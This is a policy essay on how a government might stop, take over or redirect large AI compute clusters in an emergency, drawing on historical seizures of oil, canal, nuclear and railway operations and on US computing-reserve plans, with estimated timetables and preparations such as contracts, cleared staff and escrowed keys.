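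PDVSA nevertheless restarted with the people it had left. In March, a month after the strike, the Paraguaná refinery, one of the largest in the world, was slowly starting production with 55 percent of its previous employees (Los Angeles Times, 2003). Rodríguez expected output to be near normal by the middle of that month. An American oil analyst thought PDVSA would not return to its previous state that year, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*. The newspaper listed reconfiguring the computer systems among the jobs still to do.

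GAO's figures for later years fall between these predictions. Venezuela produced an average of 2.6 million barrels a day in 2005, 16 percent less than in 2001, though Venezuelan officials disputed these numbers. The loss of staff can't explain the whole decline, because the government also raised royalties and taxes on foreign oil companies in the same period, which gave them less reason to invest.

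On these numbers, PDVSA lost around half of its workforce and had recovered most, but not all, of its output three years later. A new crew at a data centre might similarly get most of the machines working long before it used them as efficiently as the owner did. The comparison is optimistic for the government in one respect, because PDVSA still had thousands of employees who knew its wells and refineries. A crew that took over a data centre after everyone had left would start with less knowledge of the site.

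### Abadan and the Suez Canal

Iran's takeover of its oil industry looks at first like a stronger warning about losing skilled staff. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, a British firm that later became BP, produced about 660,000 barrels a day in Iran in 1950 and ran the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. Iran nationalised the company's Iranian business in the spring of 1951. The British staff left, and by 1952 Iran was producing only about 20,000 barrels a day.

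But the refinery shut down at the end of July, before the last few hundred British employees left in early October. Iran wanted tanker captains to sign receipts that treated the oil as Iranian property. The company told them not to and withdrew its tankers. With no ships to take the oil away, the storage tanks filled up and the refinery stopped.

A boycott then kept the oil off the market. The company threatened to sue anyone who bought it, and the other large oil companies avoided it. In 1952 the British authorities in Aden detained the *Rose Mary*, a tanker carrying Iranian oil. Foreign buyers had little need to take the risk, because Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq had increased production. Iranian engineers kept a small part of the refinery running for domestic use. Nobody found out whether they could have run all of it, because there was nowhere to send the products.

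A coup removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in 1953, and the next year a group of Western companies agreed to run the country's oil industry. Exports resumed almost immediately, and production passed its 1950 level within about three years. The companies brought back foreign engineers, tankers and customers at the same time, so the recovery shows that Iran had been missing at least one of these, but not which.

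The Suez Canal was a better test of skill because its customers could not easily go elsewhere. Egypt nationalised the canal company in July 1956. Ships needed pilots who knew the channel, and only about 40 of the company's roughly 200 pilots were Egyptian. In mid-September most of the foreign pilots left together, with the company's encouragement. Britain and France expected traffic to break down, which would have supported their argument for international control of the canal.

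The remaining pilots worked long hours, and Egypt recruited others from several countries, including the Soviet Union. They kept traffic close to the previous year's level of about 40 ships a day. Many British and French shipowners went on paying their tolls to the old company, so Egypt lost revenue but could still run the canal. Traffic stopped only after Israel, Britain and France attacked at the end of October and Egypt sank ships to block the channel. The canal reopened the following April.

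The pilots' departure did much less damage than experts had predicted. The old company had good reason to exaggerate how hard its work was, as any owner facing seizure would. Egypt also kept some experienced people who could teach the newcomers, and the newcomers had handled ships before. A government that took a cluster with no staff and had to recruit people who had never run one would have neither advantage.

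### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

In March 2022 Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors are a Soviet design that Russia also uses, so Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, had many people who knew the equipment. Russia still made the Ukrainian operators keep working under guard, while Rosatom sent in its own specialists.

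In October 2022, days after Russian forces detained the Ukrainian director of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, President Putin ordered the plant transferred to a Russian operating company. Managers pushed employees to sign contracts with the new company, and from February 2024 they barred from the site anyone who still worked for Energoatom, the Ukrainian owner. The plant had about 11,000 staff before the invasion. In early 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps inspectors there, reported about 4,500.

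The plant's output is weak evidence of the effect of losing its Ukrainian operators. It kept sending electricity to Ukraine for six months under occupation, with those operators at the controls. The last reactor stopped generating in September 2022, after fighting had repeatedly cut the power lines. In June 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water. No reactor had returned to normal operation by the end of 2025. Even a full Rosatom crew could not have restarted them safely without reliable power lines and water.

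Those six months do show that unwilling staff can keep a complicated plant running for a while. Nuclear operators follow detailed written procedures, and they had their own strong reason to prevent an accident near their homes. An engineer keeping a data centre's cooling running would be in a somewhat similar position, but a researcher expected to improve a model would have neither such procedures nor the fear of an accident.

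Even a reactor that has shut down needs cooling and trained people to watch it, so Russia could not have sent the operators home on the first day. AI chips are harmless when they are off, so a government that seized a cluster would have less reason than Russia had to hold staff there by force. It could shut the cluster down, let hostile staff leave and bring in its own crew when it was ready, though it would lose computing time until then.

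### The American railways

The United States took over its railways in December 1917 and kept nearly everyone who ran them. The country had entered the First World War that spring, and competing railway companies could not clear the freight piling up on the way to the eastern ports. President Woodrow Wilson acted under a 1916 law and put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. In March 1918 Congress set the owners' compensation as a yearly rent based on their average operating income over the three years ending in June 1917.

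The railways' existing officers and workers stayed on, paid by the government. During 1918 McAdoo replaced the company presidents with federal managers, most of whom he chose from the railways' own executives. He also raised wages substantially, which gave the workers a reason to stay. President Truman planned a similar arrangement for the steel mills in 1952, with the companies' own presidents as managers.

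The railways carried slightly more freight in 1918 than in 1917, itself a record year, mainly because the government ran them as one system. It could send freight by the most direct route, whichever company owned the track, and let the companies share wagons and stations. It handed the lines back in March 1920 after losing more than $1 billion on them, largely because wages and other costs rose faster than the rates it charged.

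This is the best evidence that a government can take control of a complicated industry without losing output. But the owners received a guaranteed income, most of the staff supported the war, and McAdoo asked them to do the work they already did. On similar terms, a government might well keep one or even several data centres running, and it could assign jobs to whichever company had free machines. It could not expect the same gain from pooling the machines for one training run, because even SpaceX had trouble linking its own campuses. jhallard's objection would still apply to researchers, whose work would change if the government wanted a different kind of model.

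### What carries over to AI clusters

| Case | What the government took | What happened to the staff | Who did the work afterwards | Output | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing firms' servers, Russia, 2022 | Nothing, as far as the public record shows | Many IT specialists left the country | Russian companies and remaining specialists | Computing capacity still short in 2025 | Sanctions on new equipment |
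| INTESA, 2002–03 | A contractor's offices, equipment and access | Soldiers kept them out; over 1,000 then refused to work | About 100 former staff, PDVSA and other contractors | Manual work at first; full replacement in about six months | National strike |
| PDVSA's oil, 2002–05 | Nothing new: the state already owned it | About 40 to 55 percent left or lost their jobs | Remaining staff, with soldiers guarding sites | 3 million barrels a day to 150,000; 2.6 million in 2005 | Higher taxes on foreign partners |
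| Abadan and Iran's oil, 1951–54 | Refinery and oilfields | British staff left by October 1951 | Iranian staff, on a small scale | About 660,000 barrels a day to 20,000 | Boycott, which stopped the refinery first |
| Suez Canal, 1956 | The canal company | Most foreign pilots left | Egyptian pilots and foreign recruits | Roughly normal until the war | Lost tolls |
| Zaporizhzhia, from 2022 | Nuclear plant | About 11,000 fell to 4,500 | Pressured Ukrainian staff and Russian specialists | Generated for six months, then stopped | Damaged power lines, lost cooling water |
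| US railways, 1917–20 | Use of nearly all the main lines | Stayed, with higher pay | The same managers and workers | Slightly higher in 1918 | Guaranteed income for owners |

The Abadan boycott, which made it hard for Iran to export its oil, has no close equivalent in computing, because a government that wanted compute for its own work would not need customers. A boycott by suppliers would be more damaging, since the cluster's new operator would need parts and signed firmware. Russia's experience with ordinary servers suggests that intermediaries can supply many parts at a higher price, but they could not repair firmware that only Nvidia can sign.

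Accelerators lose value much faster than the property in these older cases. Most of the oil that PDVSA failed to pump during the strike was still in the ground when its staff returned, and the Suez Canal was as useful in 1957 as it had been in 1956. Unused computing time cannot be recovered. If a cluster were useful for five years, a six-month delay like PDVSA's in replacing INTESA would waste a tenth of its life, early on, when its chips compare best with newer ones. The same delay could use up a seized model's entire lead over open-weight models. So a takeover that historians would call successful for a railway or an oil company could be a failure for a cluster.

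INTESA is the only one of the older cases in which the usual operators could control the systems remotely. The British engineers who left Abadan could no longer control the refinery, whereas a cloud company's staff might still log in to a seized cluster. Chávez's accusations show how a government might react to this risk. It could easily mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and shut out the people most able to repair it, particularly if its own crew could not interpret the logs.

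A cluster needs far fewer people than an oil company, so replacing all of them is more practical. PDVSA lost as many as 18,000 employees, while even a large AI site might need only a few hundred. If Chávez's figure was right, a group about a tenth the size of the one that refused to work helped bring INTESA's systems back into PDVSA. A government could offer a group that small very good terms. But each departure matters more when the staff is small. Five missing network engineers might delay a cluster more than a hundred missing oil workers would delay a refinery.

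How quickly a government can replace the staff also depends on whether others know the equipment and will work on it. Egypt found enough pilots abroad, and Rosatom had its own reactor specialists. Iran struggled because the Western companies that knew how to run refineries and sell their products had reasons to support the boycott. Cloud companies might be just as reluctant, so a government might do better to recruit individuals, as Egypt did. Recruiting would be much easier for an Nvidia cluster than for one built on Google's TPUs.

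## Plans for redirecting compute in an emergency

A government that only wants to stop a cluster needs control of the building and its electricity. If the owner refused to shut the machines down, officials could enter the site and have electricians disconnect it. They would also have to disable the backup generators. They should warn the utility, since suddenly losing a customer the size of Colossus 1 could disturb the grid. The electricity meter would show whether the machines had stopped.

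A shutdown is easy to reverse. A training run would lose only the work done since its last checkpoint. The owner would mostly lose money. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX, idle capacity wastes about $41 million a day. Customers who relied on the site for inference could suffer more, so officials would need to know beforehand which of them provide essential services. A large owner could carry on the same work at another site, so a government trying to stop it would have to find all of the owner's sites.

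Putting the machines to new work takes much more help. Someone has to keep the site running, give the new users accounts, install their programs and fix whatever goes wrong. Most emergency plans therefore assume the owner is willing to help, and in the one large trial so far, the owners volunteered.

### The COVID-19 consortium

In March 2020 Dario Gil, the head of IBM's research division, proposed pooling supercomputers for coronavirus research. *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2022) describes how IBM, the White House science office, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) organised this within a week. Brase, Campbell and their colleagues, who wrote the paper, helped to run the consortium and are proud of it, but they also list its failures.

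The members worked together "without exchange of money or contracts", Gil told a panel. They agreed to a short statement of intent, under which each would provide computers and experts free of charge, accept its own risks and not try to influence the others. In its first year the consortium grew to 43 members with about 600 petaflops between them and took on more than 90 projects, according to Route Fifty.

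A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and supercomputer centres normally count high-precision operations. An Nvidia H100 does about 34 trillion of those a second, so roughly 18,000 H100s would match the whole consortium's computing speed on paper. Colossus 1 has about 150,000 H100s. But the consortium's computers were spread over dozens of sites, and each project used only one or a few of the computers.

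The organisers could work quickly because the NSF already had a system for allocating supercomputer time, which handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. Gil approached the White House on 17 March. The application process was ready on the 22nd, the first proposal arrived on the 24th and the first project started on the 26th.

Scientists from many organisations judged each proposal's likely benefit, whether the method would work, whether the project needed a supercomputer and whether the team had used one before. A second committee, from the organisations that provided the computers, then matched the project to a machine. Researchers could ask for a system they already knew, and the committee offered another if that one was unsuitable. Finally, the researchers went through the host's ordinary process for new users, the only stage that required a signed agreement. The organisers expected this to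 be slow, but the hosts gave these requests priority and typically finished in a day or two.

Experts from the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's members helped researchers adapt their programs to the machines. The consortium's website lists a group of Nvidia researchers who would optimise projects, Intel engineers who would improve code, and Microsoft data scientists. Among the smaller companies, Atrio packaged programs to run on different members' systems, and MathWorks helped researchers spread calculations over many processors. A Duke University team used Microsoft's cloud to simulate air flow through one ventilator shared between patients, and the results enabled the team to apply for emergency authorisation from the US drugs regulator.

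The consortium eventually supported over 115 projects. Brase and colleagues call its direct effect on the pandemic mixed, because the projects closest to patients were less successful than those in basic science. They suggest that medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, had trouble getting patient data and lacked connections to the people treating patients. Because there were no contracts, the members could support only open research that the teams would publish, which excluded much of the private work on drugs.

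Even though the hosts were willing, the staff had much more work, and other scientific projects had to wait while the machines were used for research on the virus. The organisers had no time to connect the members' computers to a common system of accounts, which would have made it easier to match projects to machines and to track how much computing each project used.

The consortium's experience shows that new users can start work within days when the owner's staff stay and want to help. It offers little evidence of what would happen with an unwilling owner. The consortium also favored users with supercomputer experience, so its speed is a poor guide to how quickly an agency that has never used a supercomputer could start.

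### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

In December 2020 the government published a notice in its official journal, the Federal Register (2020), asking for ideas for a permanent version of the consortium. It received seven responses. In October 2021 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the blueprint, *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021).

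The reserve would bring together government agencies, universities, non-profit organisations and companies that could provide computers, software, data or skilled people. Members would make agreements beforehand, and some would receive money for extra capacity, which they could use for their own work in normal times. In an emergency they would have to hand over a much larger part of the system, along with support staff.

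A small programme office would write the rules for activating the reserve. When a crisis met those rules, it would ask a separate federal body for approval, and it could also request activation for an unforeseen crisis. Researchers would then submit proposals, and the office would match them to machines, give them access and follow their progress. After the crisis, it would return the machines to their usual work and record what had gone wrong.

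The council included software, data and expertise because the consortium's organisers had found that computers alone weren't enough. *Pandemic Informatics (2020)*, a paper from the computing research community that the council cites, had recommended keeping experts in applications, software, data and system operations "on call". NSF's slides, *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, add that researchers start sooner if data, sharing agreements and code are in place beforehand. Some of the necessary data belongs to companies, so the reserve would also need a secure way to use it.

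Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells supercomputers, said in its response that members shouldn't be free to refuse once their machines matched a need. It also warned that a crisis could disrupt the reserve's own computers. For example, a cyberattack on a cloud company might disable the machines that the government was counting on to respond.

By August 2024 the National Strategic Computing Reserve had a pilot office but still wasn't operating. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, describe a one-day exercise in which 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, talked through scenarios of a large gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier, without moving any computing jobs or opening any accounts. The participants hadn't settled how large a crisis should trigger the reserve, or whether it should support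 only research or also daily decisions such as evacuation routes.

They worried mainly about the law. They thought agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but that getting permission to share resources could take months, even in a crisis, and might need an order from the president or a new law. Agencies that must publish their data also expected trouble working with companies that must keep theirs private. If willing agencies of the same government have this much difficulty, negotiating an emergency agreement with a private owner could easily take longer than carrying out the plan that depends on it.

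According to NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, the pilot office's members include the Army, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the NSF. The latest activity NITRD lists is a workshop in March 2025. NITRD's *DECIDE Workshop Preread* (2025), written for that event, still described the reserve in the future tense. There is no public sign that anyone has activated the reserve.

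### Reserve ships and their crews

The council compared its reserve to the US Merchant Marine, the civilian ships and sailors that the military can call on in wartime. The government also owns cargo ships that it keeps in port with reduced crews. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, each ship must have a full crew, habitable living quarters and ready cargo gear within five days of an activation order.

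In September 2019 the military's Transportation Command ordered 33 of its 61 government-owned sealift ships to activate at once, without notice. Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019) calls this the largest such test in the command's history. Of the 33 ships, 27 (82 percent) were ready for sea within five days, compared with a target of 80 percent, according to The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019).

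The fleet as a whole was in worse condition. Inside Defense reports that the command considered only 39 of the 61 ships ready for tasking and concluded that less than half the fleet would be fully prepared to leave for a major operation. These failures seem to have come mostly from the ships themselves, and the command's report stressed the need to replace them.

The exercise therefore doesn't prove a shortage of sailors, but it was too short to rule one out. Mercogliano, in *Turbo Activation 19-Plus*, counts 32 ships that got under way, plus four on other exercises, the most since the Iraq war deployments of 2003. Keeping them at sea for months would have required relief crews. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation*, on a later test, notes that brief activations don't show whether there are enough people. Parts and sailors could also have been taken from ships of the same class that stayed in port.

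In 2017 a working group convened by the US Maritime Administration estimated that a long mobilisation would need about 13,600 qualified sailors and that about 11,800 were available. Most of those available already had jobs on commercial ships. A government would have the same problem with cluster engineers, because those with the right experience are already running other clusters. It could find 30 of them for a week without much trouble, but if it kept them for a year, or seized several sites at once, their employers' clusters would start to have failures.

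The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the council's other comparison, handles this better. Airlines promise aircraft to the military and in return can compete for its peacetime business. They must have at least four crews for each promised aircraft. In August 2021, the Pentagon activated 18 aircraft from six airlines to help move people who had left Afghanistan. The airlines' own pilots flew them on routes the military chose, so the military did not have to learn to operate the planes.

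### Who would run a national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It asked Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The companies would presumably have kept running their machines.

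That would have resembled the original Manhattan Project in more than name. The government owned the plants, but DuPont operated the reactors at Hanford, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. All of them had agreed to the work, and the government had built the plants for it. A project that took an existing cluster from its owner would start without a willing operator or a purpose-built facility.

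One objection to the commission's plan is that China might interfere. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, argued that China wouldn't stand by while the United States raced for a decisive lead, and might steal the results or sabotage the data centres. A few enormous sites would be easy to identify, and a crew that had just taken one over would struggle to defend it.

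A national project could also move compute from several laboratories to one leading company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* comes close to suggesting this when it discusses a monopoly on advanced training. The leading company would know how to use the extra chips, and its engineers could start with inference and small experiments. But four separate clusters of 100,000 GPUs wouldn't work as one cluster of 400,000. SpaceX couldn't make its own campuses work together as it wanted. The leading company would also have to send engineers to each new site or persuade its rivals to keep running them.

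Federal initiatives since then have mostly avoided taking anything over:

- The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure for priority access in a national emergency. The operators would be parties to the agreements, so they would almost certainly run the machines. This is the closest that published federal policy comes to an emergency plan for AI compute. Such contracts needn't be public, and it is hard to tell how many the Pentagon has signed.
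- Under the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, the national laboratories run some machines themselves but rely on Nvidia and Oracle for the largest planned ones.
- The National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computers, data and other tools from agencies and companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It began as a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports that the NSF is making it permanent, with an operations centre to coordinate the partners and train users. The partners run the machines.

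The National AI Research Resource is a modest programme for researchers, but it could do some of the reserve's work. Its operations centre will need a standing process for reviewing requests and giving people access, whereas the COVID-19 consortium had to borrow one. If that process worked well, an emergency office could use the same staff and accounts. However, the programme would still serve willing researchers using machines that partners had agreed to provide.

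OpenAI's proposal for "strategic compute" does include technical operators, but it leaves open what they would do if they disagreed with the work.

### A timetable for four uses

How long a takeover takes depends on how much the owner helps. In the table below, full cooperation means that the owner's staff keep running the site and help the new users. With partial cooperation, the owner leaves its facilities staff in place and hands over accounts, encryption keys and documents, but its cluster engineers and researchers don't help. With no cooperation, the staff have left and the owner has withdrawn the accounts and keys, but the machines are undamaged.

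All the times are estimates for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s in 12,500 servers. The times for running a model and for scientific work are how long it would take to get most of the cluster busy.

| Use | Full cooperation | Partial cooperation | No cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the machines | Minutes to hours | Hours | Hours to a day |
| Run an existing model | 1 to 2 weeks | 4 to 7 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks |
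| Ordinary scientific computing | 1 to 4 weeks | 4 to 9 weeks | 6 to 12 weeks |
| Train a frontier model | 8 to 10 months | 15 to 18 months | 16 to 20 months, if it succeeds |

With full cooperation, getting a model running takes one to two weeks because the crew only has to load and test it. With partial cooperation, the government also needs one or two weeks to gather a crew, and the crew needs two or three weeks to learn the site. With no cooperation, the crew has to regain control of the servers. At 15 minutes per server, 50 technicians would need a little over a week and a half to do this for 12,500 servers, or two weeks with some allowance for locked machines. Rebuilding the network settings and installing software might take another two to four weeks, during which the crew would also learn the site.

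These ranges don't account for bad luck, and commercial handovers suggest treating them with some caution. Even with the owner's full help, Anthropic's build-up at Colossus 1 may have taken almost two months. But a crew could use a few hundred servers to answer questions weeks before the rest were ready.

Scientific computing follows the same steps, except that the crew tests simulation programs instead of a model. This would take one to four weeks if the programs already ran on Nvidia chips and much longer if they didn't. The COVID-19 consortium started its first project two days after the first proposal, but that was a single project on a machine whose users already did similar work.

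For training, the table uses the same run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations as the earlier calculation. If the owner's staff kept the cluster doing useful work 80 percent of the time, the run would take about seven months, and preparing the data and settings might add one to three. A new team with public software might keep it doing useful work perhaps 44 percent of the time, so the run would take a little over a year, and preparation might take three to six months. If the owner did not cooperate at all, getting the cluster back into working order would add another month or two.

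The preparation times are the least reliable of these figures, because nobody has measured how long an assembled team needs to prepare for a frontier run. For a much smaller run, like the one for Kimi K2.5, preparation would be almost the whole delay.

Fifteen months is much longer than the lag of open-weight models. If that lag stayed about the same, a government that began training without the owner's researchers would probably finish with a model worse than one it could download by then. Even ten months would be too slow for most emergencies. An emergency plan should therefore focus on running existing models or simulations, and treat training as a separate project with willing staff.

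The table applies to Google's and Amazon's chips only for stopping the machines, because any other estimate would depend on getting the owner's control systems.

### What a plan has to arrange beforehand

Much of the delay comes from tasks a government could do before an emergency. Suppose it had a crew ready to travel within three or four days, 100 technicians instead of 50, and software it had already tested on the same type of server. Regaining control might then take one week, installation one or two, and loading and testing a model up to one. An uncooperative owner's cluster could be running a model in three to five weeks instead of six to ten. By these estimates, preparation could save about as much time as partial cooperation.

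#### Contracts that include the operators

The most useful preparation is a contract for a working service. It would specify the number of chips, the notice period, the price and which customers lose their capacity first. It would also require the owner to keep providing power, cooling and repairs at the site, and to maintain its accounts and manufacturers' licences. The government could then use a priority order to enforce an arrangement that both sides had already tested, instead of settling the details during the emergency.

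The council estimated that agencies would need 20 percent more capacity than they normally use. An agency that owns a supercomputer can afford this, but 20 percent of the $670 billion that the biggest technology companies spend each year is $134 billion. A reserve of AI compute would therefore have to consist of machines that do other work until the government calls for them.

Companies would charge for that promise. At an illustrative 5 percent of the normal rent, a claim on the capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX would cost $750 million a year, the most the Defense Production Act fund may hold. The government could instead, for example, give companies that join an advantage in bidding for its ordinary cloud contracts, as it does with the airlines.

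Tenants have the strongest objection. A laboratory that had planned a training run around a rented cluster would lose months if the government displaced it, and might get no compensation. Owners would have to disclose the risk to their customers, some of whom would go elsewhere. Contracts are also least useful in the cases where the government most needs them, because a company that expects to be in conflict with the government won't sign one, and a company that has signed can't stop its engineers from resigning.

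#### Cleared staff

The government would need the names of perhaps 30 cluster engineers, a few inference specialists and enough technicians to work through thousands of servers. It should arrange their security clearances beforehand, which can take months. Route Fifty reports that Gil has proposed a volunteer corps of scientists modeled on the National Guard. The same idea could work for engineers.

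Such a corps would cost little compared with the machines. Paying 60 specialists $100,000 a year each to remain available and attend drills would cost the government $6 million a year, or about three and a half hours' rent on Anthropic's SpaceX capacity.

Keeping the list of engineers useful would be harder. Clearance rules would exclude many foreign engineers. People change jobs, and their knowledge of a particular generation of chips becomes outdated within a few years. Some would work for the company whose cluster the government had seized. Employers might also refuse to release staff in an emergency that threatened their own sites.

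#### Tested software

A government could prepare a complete installation for common Nvidia servers, with Linux, drivers, a scheduler, an inference program and one or more open-weight models. Its staff could practice using it on a government cluster. The council estimated $2 million a year for a platform to connect the reserve's different machines and run users' programs on them. That looks low for AI clusters because it would pay for only a handful of experienced engineers.

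The software would need regular revision because new chips arrive every year or two, and drivers that work on one generation may not support the next. The crew would still have to tune the network at each site, and the software would be useless on a TPU or Trainium cluster.

An open-weight model might also be unsuited to a particular emergency. The government would have to test several in advance on the tasks it expected, such as translating messages, finding flaws in software or summarising reports, and repeat the tests as better models came out. Otherwise it would have to choose a model during a crisis without test results.

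#### Stored copies of key systems

A crew taking over an unfamiliar site would most need the cabling plan, the network settings, the repair log, a list of unreliable machines and the means of unlocking the servers. At a Google or Amazon site, it would also need the control software. Owners could deposit all of this with a third party, under an agreement on when the government could obtain it. Companies that buy software already use a similar arrangement, in which a neutral firm keeps the source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt.

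Storage would cost very little, but security would cost a great deal because a collection of several companies' passwords and control systems would be a very attractive target for spies and criminals. A safer arrangement would leave each encrypted copy at the owner's site and divide the key between, for example, the owner, a court and a federal agency, so that any two of them could open it. The owner then couldn't block access alone, and the agency couldn't gain access alone.

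The owners would still object, with some reason, because a government that could unlock a cluster could use an emergency as an excuse to read a company's models and its customers' data. The council's separation between the office that runs the reserve and the body that approves its activation therefore matters at least as much for AI compute as for scientific compute. A deposit can also become useless without anyone noticing, since a cluster's settings change every week. A written promise to hand things over isn't enough if officials ignore it, as happened with INTESA in Venezuela.

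#### Drills

The council wanted the computing reserve to hold at least one exercise a year. In a drill for AI compute, the government should go beyond the 2024 discussion by giving an owner short notice, moving real jobs onto part of a cluster and measuring how long that takes. Occasionally the crew should work from the stored documents alone, while the owner's engineers watch and step in only to prevent damage. That would test the estimates for partial cooperation, which nobody has checked.

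At Anthropic's rate, taking all of that capacity for two days would cost about $82 million, and taking 5 percent of it about $4 million. A government could reduce the cost by using a new cluster that had no customers yet, although new clusters have more faults.

Companies would object to the interruption, and some would prepare for the drill by sending their best people to the site. The sealift exercises show how a short test can mislead. A crew that started and ran a cluster for two days would learn whether the passwords worked and the software loaded. It would have to stay for at least a month to learn whether it could handle failing chips, lapsed licences and a shortage of spare parts.
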